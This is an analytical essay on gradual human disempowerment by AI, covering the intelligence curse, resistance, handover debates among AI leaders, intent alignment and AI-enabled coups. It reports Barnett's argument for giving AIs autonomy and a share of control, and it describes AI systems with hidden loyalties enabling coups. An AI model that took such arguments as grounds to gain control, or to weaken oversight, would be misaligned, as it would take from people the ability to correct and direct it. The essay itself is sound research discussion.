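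Growth can hide the difference. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, pays 60 of them in wages and then grows tenfold. If wages fall from 60% to 12% of output, workers receive 120 units, twice as much as before. If wages fall to 3%, they receive 30 units, half as much as before. Even with 120 units, workers could be worse off if AI companies had bid up the price of land and energy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* claims that a permanent loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody became poorer. Kulveit and coauthors call relative disempowerment in the economy "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its choosing. The paper also claims that the loss could lead to extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish and would have no means of securing it.

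Under the first claim, disempowerment is a harm in itself, and under the second it is also an existential risk factor. These two problems require different kinds of prevention. A guaranteed supply of food, land and energy might prevent extinction, but it would not restore people's influence.

The claim that losing influence is itself a catastrophe depends on a value judgement, that humanity's potential includes choosing its own future, whereas the extinction claim is a prediction about what would happen to people without power. Bostrom was undecided about a similar case in 2002, and Kulveit and coauthors are not entirely consistent. They write that relative disempowerment in culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself", and worry mainly that people would be less able to correct harmful trends. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, notes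 that some versions could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management. It is more concerned about people handing over control unintentionally, in a way that few would endorse.

### What would make the loss permanent

Both claims require the loss to last. Kulveit and coauthors call it "effectively irreversible" and give several reasons, the most distinctive being that people would lose the means of reversing it. Strikes, boycotts and revolts work because their targets depend on the people who take part. Past regimes also ran on human labour, so they tended to collapse if they failed to support basic human needs, whereas an automated state could neglect those needs indefinitely.

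Competition would also discourage anyone from reversing the shift to AI. A country that restored human decision-making might fall behind its rivals, and companies would look for ways around any rule that cost them money. People would stop training for work they expected AI to take over, leaving fewer able to do it. Kulveit and coauthors consider limits on AI's role mostly stopgaps whose success depends on international coordination.

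These are good reasons to expect that reversal would be difficult, but they do not show that it would be impossible, and nobody has estimated how likely it would be. Greaves's example of the dictatorship suggests that a loss does not have to be strictly irreversible to count as a catastrophe. But the argument also allows for AI systems that do what their operators ask. If those operators agreed to restore human control, the systems would presumably help. The loss would then be permanent only if the operators could not agree, no longer understood the systems well enough to change them, or preferred things as they were, which is partly a problem of power concentration.

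Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to model the point of no return. In this account, governments keep moving experts and money from long-term planning to the latest crisis, until they can no longer challenge AI decisions. The simulation reaches an irreversible state after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These estimates come from a model, not from observations of real institutions, so they illustrate the argument but add little support for it.

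### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) developed the argument about the state in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in April. They assume that governments and large companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power. If AI can do almost all work, the first reason disappears and the second becomes weaker. The "intelligence curse" is the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that expected no return from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

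The name refers to the resource curse. A government that earns its money from oil or minerals does not need a productive population to tax, so it can neglect education and public services. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large body of scholarship that links oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth.

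Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse in oil states. An oil state still needs people to run its army and civil service, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. Neither would be true of a fully automated state. They suggest that one warning sign would be governments coming to depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as oil states depend on oil. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of average government revenue in 2022.

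Oil revenue does not always lead to neglect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. *Defying the resource curse* (Hertog, 2010) found that several Gulf monarchies had built profitable, well-managed state companies, contrary to the usual generalisations. Norway has saved its oil money in a public fund worth over $300,000 per citizen.

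Drago and Laine discuss several of these exceptions. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it discovered oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before AI replaces most workers. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, so it is not a good test of a government that does not need its people. Oman's rulers built a welfare state partly because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt this would happen again, because AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless and a ruler who gives in to a threat can later return to repression.

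The exceptions show that a government's source of revenue does not determine how it treats people. They offer less reassurance about AI, because every oil state still needs people for something. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show what good institutions achieve. A second reader thought that the use of AI for coups, propaganda or lobbying would threaten people sooner than slow economic incentives. The reply was that crises can make incentives take effect quickly, and that coups become easier once people have lost their economic role.

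Drago and Laine propose three remedies, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. The first is to build defences against AI-related disasters, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to repair insecure software, because a disaster would lead to calls for central control. The second is to spread AI widely, first as tools that make workers more productive, which they acknowledge would help only temporarily, and later as systems that each serve and earn money for one person. The third is to strengthen democratic institutions.

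### Evidence on how much work AI can replace

How much time such tools would gain depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do whole jobs. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) can help to track this. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects, but newer models are more capable.

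A rapid rise in later scores would support the premise that AI can eventually replace human work across many tasks. It would also cast doubt on whether the productivity tools Drago and Laine favour could keep people economically necessary for long.

The index does not measure whether clients have stopped hiring people, and it measures influence even less directly. A freelancer who loses all her work can still vote, and a board of directors can hand its decisions to AI without dismissing anyone. To measure influence, Kulveit and coauthors suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the share of popular media that people create, and how effectively democratic processes still influence policy.

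### Would people resist?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in August 2026 that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them and organise, and their resistance can slow or redirect a technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

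Jedlička also expects the response to differ between countries. The European Union's labour protections might soften the effects of automation, while China's government could control deployment more tightly. Such differences are a problem for any account in which disempowerment is global, although Kulveit and coauthors would expect competition to pressure the countries that held back.

The charge that Kulveit and coauthors ignore resistance is only partly fair. They ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". They argue that companies that profit from automation would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that unions would lose leverage once AI could replace their members. Governments could use AI to predict and suppress protest, which would remove revolution as a last resort. They also believe intervention is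 still possible and propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and better democratic processes, all of which depend on people acting together. Jedlička acknowledges the passage on revolution but considers it peripheral.

Jedlička is more persuasive about timing. Kulveit and coauthors mostly explain why resistance would fail after AI has replaced people, but protests are likely to begin much earlier, while employers and governments still need people. Early resistance could change which technologies companies deploy and which laws governments pass, so a model that leaves it out may overstate how smoothly disempowerment would proceed.

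The historical cases are better evidence that people will resist than that their resistance will succeed. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts from them, and a strike after AI had replaced them would have cost the studios very little.

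## The dispute since 2025 over what counts and who loses

Kasirzadeh's account is compatible with *Gradual Disempowerment*, since AI could erode people's influence and the weakened society could then collapse. The two differ over whether a permanent loss of influence is an existential catastrophe if no collapse follows.

### How the definition changes the risk

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI erodes human influence. Unrecoverable collapse has a probability of 2% if influence stays intact and 6% if it erodes. If only collapse counts as an existential catastrophe, the total risk is

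0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 6% = 4%

Now suppose that one erosion in five is permanent and that permanent loss of influence also counts as a catastrophe. Permanent loss then contributes a 10% chance of catastrophe. Collapse contributes 1% from cases where influence stays intact and 2.4% from cases where it erodes only temporarily, for a total of 13.4%.

The choice of definition also changes which precautions look worthwhile:

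| Precaution | Risk if only collapse counts | Risk if permanent loss of influence also counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 13.4% |
| Resilience: collapse after erosion falls from 6% to 3% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| Reversibility: permanent erosions fall from one in five to one in ten | 4% | 8.7% |
| Prevention: the chance of erosion falls from 50% to 25% | 3% | 7.7% |

Resilience, which might mean backup power grids and food reserves, removes more than a third of the risk under the narrower definition and less than a tenth under the broader one. Reversibility, which might mean training enough people to take decisions back from AI, removes about a third of the risk under the broader definition and none under the narrower one. Preventing the erosion helps under both, so people can agree on prevention without settling the definition.

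The figures are based on the assumption that collapse is equally likely whether people lose influence temporarily or permanently. If people who had permanently lost influence were worse at handling a crisis, reversibility would also reduce the risk of collapse.

Nobody knows the probabilities, and the share of erosions of human control that become permanent is especially hard to estimate. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list permanent disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and irreversible collapse, one that can occur even if people remain prosperous. But they hold that delegating decisions to AI does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI, the means to replace it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain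 how people would lose all three.

### Would permanent loss of influence matter if people lived well?

The broader definition treats permanent powerlessness as all or nothing. Suppose instead that it destroys some fraction *d* of humanity's potential, while collapse destroys all of it. In the invented example, permanent loss without collapse has a probability of 9.4%, so the expected loss is

4% + 9.4% × *d*

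With *d* at 100%, this is 13.4%, as before. With *d* at 10%, it is about 4.9%, and most of that again comes from collapse. If AI systems would run the future better than people, *d* is negative. Much of the disagreement about whether gradual disempowerment is a terminal harm is about *d*.

One reason to think *d* is large is that people may value governing themselves for its own sake. People in a colony with good roads and honest courts may still want independence. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo makes a case of this kind against "handover", the idea that humanity should entrust its future to a benevolent AI. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to it.

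Control also lets people correct mistakes. If an AI system's idea of a good life is slightly wrong, people can change it only if they still have influence. So even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want the arrangement to be reversible, unless they are very confident in the AI.

According to Teslo, the blogger Scott Alexander seems to prefer a handover in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish this. Most of what Kulveit and coauthors describe also fails to meet Alexander's condition, since companies and ministries in their account give up control under competitive pressure and without any such check.

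Matthew Barnett's objection is more radical because it gives weight to the interests of the AI systems themselves. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the primary goal. In *Quick takes* on the same forum, Barnett adds that even unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and share many human moral concepts. Barnett considers it arbitrary, from an impartial point of view, to favour human values over theirs, and would grant AIs some control of the future, as people do with their children.

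A historical comparison supports this side. Industrialisation reduced the relative power of the aristocracy, yet many aristocrats lived no worse, and most other people eventually lived much better. Similarly, humans might live on property and investments, as retired people do now, while AI systems do most of the work.

Property would not preserve human influence, however. Suppose people start with 90% of all capital, AI systems own the rest, and all capital earns 5% a year. People spend enough of their income that their holdings grow by only 2% a year, while the AI systems reinvest everything. After a century, people own seven times as much as before, but their share has fallen to about a third. This is relative disempowerment with secure property rights, and people would then rely on the AI systems that own most of the capital to keep those rights secure. The aristocrats were safer because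 they became citizens of states that still needed human cooperation.

Barnett's argument also depends on AI systems having experiences that matter morally, which nobody has established. 80,000 Hours is concerned that systems with no conscious experience might gradually replace people, or that fierce competition between digital agents might remove most of what is valuable. If either happened, *d* could be close to 100% even for someone who places no special value on human control. The case for worthy successors is therefore a reason to learn more about AI minds before any irreversible transfer of control.

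### The argument among AI leaders in November 2026

By late 2026, AI companies were arguing about these questions in public. In October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard on what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. Ball said people share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI published an adapted version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on November 18 as a statement of Ball's own views.

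An employee of a large AI company told Teslo something similar. The employee did not prefer permanent human disempowerment but saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and still thought disempowerment much better than everyone dying. A person can hold this view and also think that *d* is large.

On November 25, the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a stronger view at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society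 to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

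Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that he compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, saying a more efficient ruler still has no right to rule. His position values self-government highly, even when giving it up would improve results. Axios stood by its report.

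Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Castro noted that Altman, who had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", had stated a position close to Amodei's.

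Commentators disagreed about whether to believe the denial. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). Connor Williams replied in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit. The evidence about employees comes from unnamed sources and informal impressions, so it shows that some hold the view but not how many.

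Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear for a single task, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car does not steer but still chooses the destination.

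Gradual disempowerment is a danger because people could delegate so many tasks to AI that it ends up governing, without anyone having decided that it should. A minister might let AI draft the budget, forecast its effects and answer objections to it. Parliament would still vote, but its members might be unable to judge the budget or produce an alternative. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has a similar fear that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics any more.

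Mowshowitz thinks opposing a handover of control to AI is easier than avoiding one. He thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, agreement among executives that people should stay in control is weak evidence that people will.

### Would intent alignment prevent it?

An intent-aligned AI system would presumably warn its users if they were about to lose control of their society. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the scenario was plausible if developers could align each system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. People with capable, honest advisers could notice the problem and act on it. 80,000 Hours lists a similar objection, that advanced AI might help people solve the problem by default.

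The coauthors replied that competition works at many levels and that races to the bottom could remain hard to stop. In an invented example, two companies each earn 10 if both keep people in charge of important decisions. If only one automates those decisions, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. If both automate, each earns 6. Each company earns more by automating whatever its competitor does, so an adviser whose job is to maximize its profits would recommend automation. Both companies then earn 6 instead of 10, even though both advisers did their job and foresaw the result.

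An enforceable agreement would let both companies earn 10. Aligned AI could make agreements easier to reach and enforce by drafting terms, checking compliance and finding compromises that human negotiators would miss. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI reduces the difficulty of coordination faster than it raises the rewards for defecting. The coauthors accepted that alignment might be enough if coordination were easy. If it were hard, people could lose control while fully understanding what was happening.

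Coordination can also fail because the people who benefit from an agreement are not the ones who can make it. Two companies might both prefer to automate and pay a small fine, even if this harms former employees and voters. Intent alignment would not change this, because companies or governments would operate most large systems. 80,000 Hours describes a corporate board that overrules its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. Although the AI is working for the board as intended, the board has lost its freedom to choose because investors punish it for rejecting the AI's advice.

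The economist Tyler Cowen was unpersuaded for other reasons. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, he calls the paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen, but asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with plenty of human ownership, because people can already copy strong models such as DeepSeek's cheaply. He also observes that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but that societies hardly ever unite in this way. AI systems in China and America also seem unlikely to collude against humans, so Cowen considers permanent checks and balances more likely.

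His point about collusion is a good reply to stories in which machines conspire, but Kulveit and coauthors describe a loss of influence "without any coordinated power-seeking". In the example of the two companies, the lack of an agreement causes the trouble. More competing AI systems would make a conspiracy harder but could worsen the race.

Cowen's question about control is harder to dismiss. Humanity has never steered history by common decision, and influence within countries is very unequal. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Kulveit and coauthors need to claim only that institutions have served people tolerably well because the institutions depended on them, which is a weaker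 claim than that humans were in control. It is compatible with Cowen's observation, but it makes the baseline harder to measure, because a researcher would have to separate the influence people lost to AI from influence they never had.

Human ownership is the strongest part of Cowen's reply. If most people owned shares in AI companies and could direct how those companies behaved, firms that no longer needed workers would still answer to people. But shareholders would need real decision rights, and those who always accepted an AI adviser's recommendation would have little influence even if they received an income.

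### Do people lose power to AI systems or to other people?

Greenblatt also worried about power concentration, in which some people use AI to gain far more power than others, and thought it called for different remedies. If a hundred people direct aligned AI systems that run the economy and the army, billions of others have lost their influence but humans are still in control. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that control is relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it.

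*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how this could happen quickly. They argued that seizing or keeping power has always required the cooperation of many people, and that AI could remove this requirement. A coup leader with automated forces would depend only on how developers had designed those forces. They were most concerned about AI systems loyal to an institution's leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

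In an AI-enabled coup, people lose leverage because nobody needs them, as they do in the accounts by Kulveit and coauthors and in the essays on the intelligence curse. The difference is who gains that leverage, and this changes the value of intent alignment. Aligning AI systems with their operators protects people from systems that pursue their own goals, but it also makes those systems more reliable for someone using them to seize power. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended that AI systems refuse to assist in coups, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several parties share access to powerful capabilities.

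Measures that reduce the pressure to automate can make it easier for a small group to seize power, and the reverse is also true. A strong central authority could stop companies and countries from racing to automate, which is why Bostrom considered a singleton, but it would also be the most valuable institution for a small group to capture. Spreading AI widely makes capture harder, but it also creates more competitors who each feel pressure to delegate to AI. A limit on automation that several independent governments monitored and enforced might avoid both problems, but it would be much harder to negotiate.

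The LessWrong post *human empowerment in an ai society* treats domination by other people and loss of power to AI as a single problem, because it counts any human loss of causal influence as disempowerment. It argues that asking why power grabs succeed is more useful than focusing on the greed of those who attempt them. This approach works well for some safeguards. For example, requiring several people in separate institutions to approve the use of force prevents both an ambitious general and a malfunctioning system from acting alone. But the approach obscures a difference in who could reverse the loss. A hundred human rulers could choose to share power again, and their successors might be more generous. If AI systems held the power and people could no longer direct them, no human decision would be enough to restore it.

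Power concentration could also be a stage in the loss of power to AI. 80,000 Hours expects that the first companies and politicians to adopt AI will initially gain power, which encourages others to follow. The winners may then be unable to overrule their AI systems without losing to a rival. In reply to Greenblatt, the *Gradual Disempowerment* coauthors argued that slower change makes a power grab harder to distinguish from ordinary growth to keep up with competitors.

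An early warning system would therefore need to measure separately how many people can affect important decisions and how often people overrule AI recommendations. If fewer people could affect decisions but those people could still overrule their AI systems, power would be moving to a few people, and antitrust law and checks on the executive would be more urgent. If many people kept formal authority but could hardly ever use it against the AI's advice, breaking up companies would do little. These people would need realistic alternatives to following that advice, including agreements that protected them from competitors who delegated more to AI.
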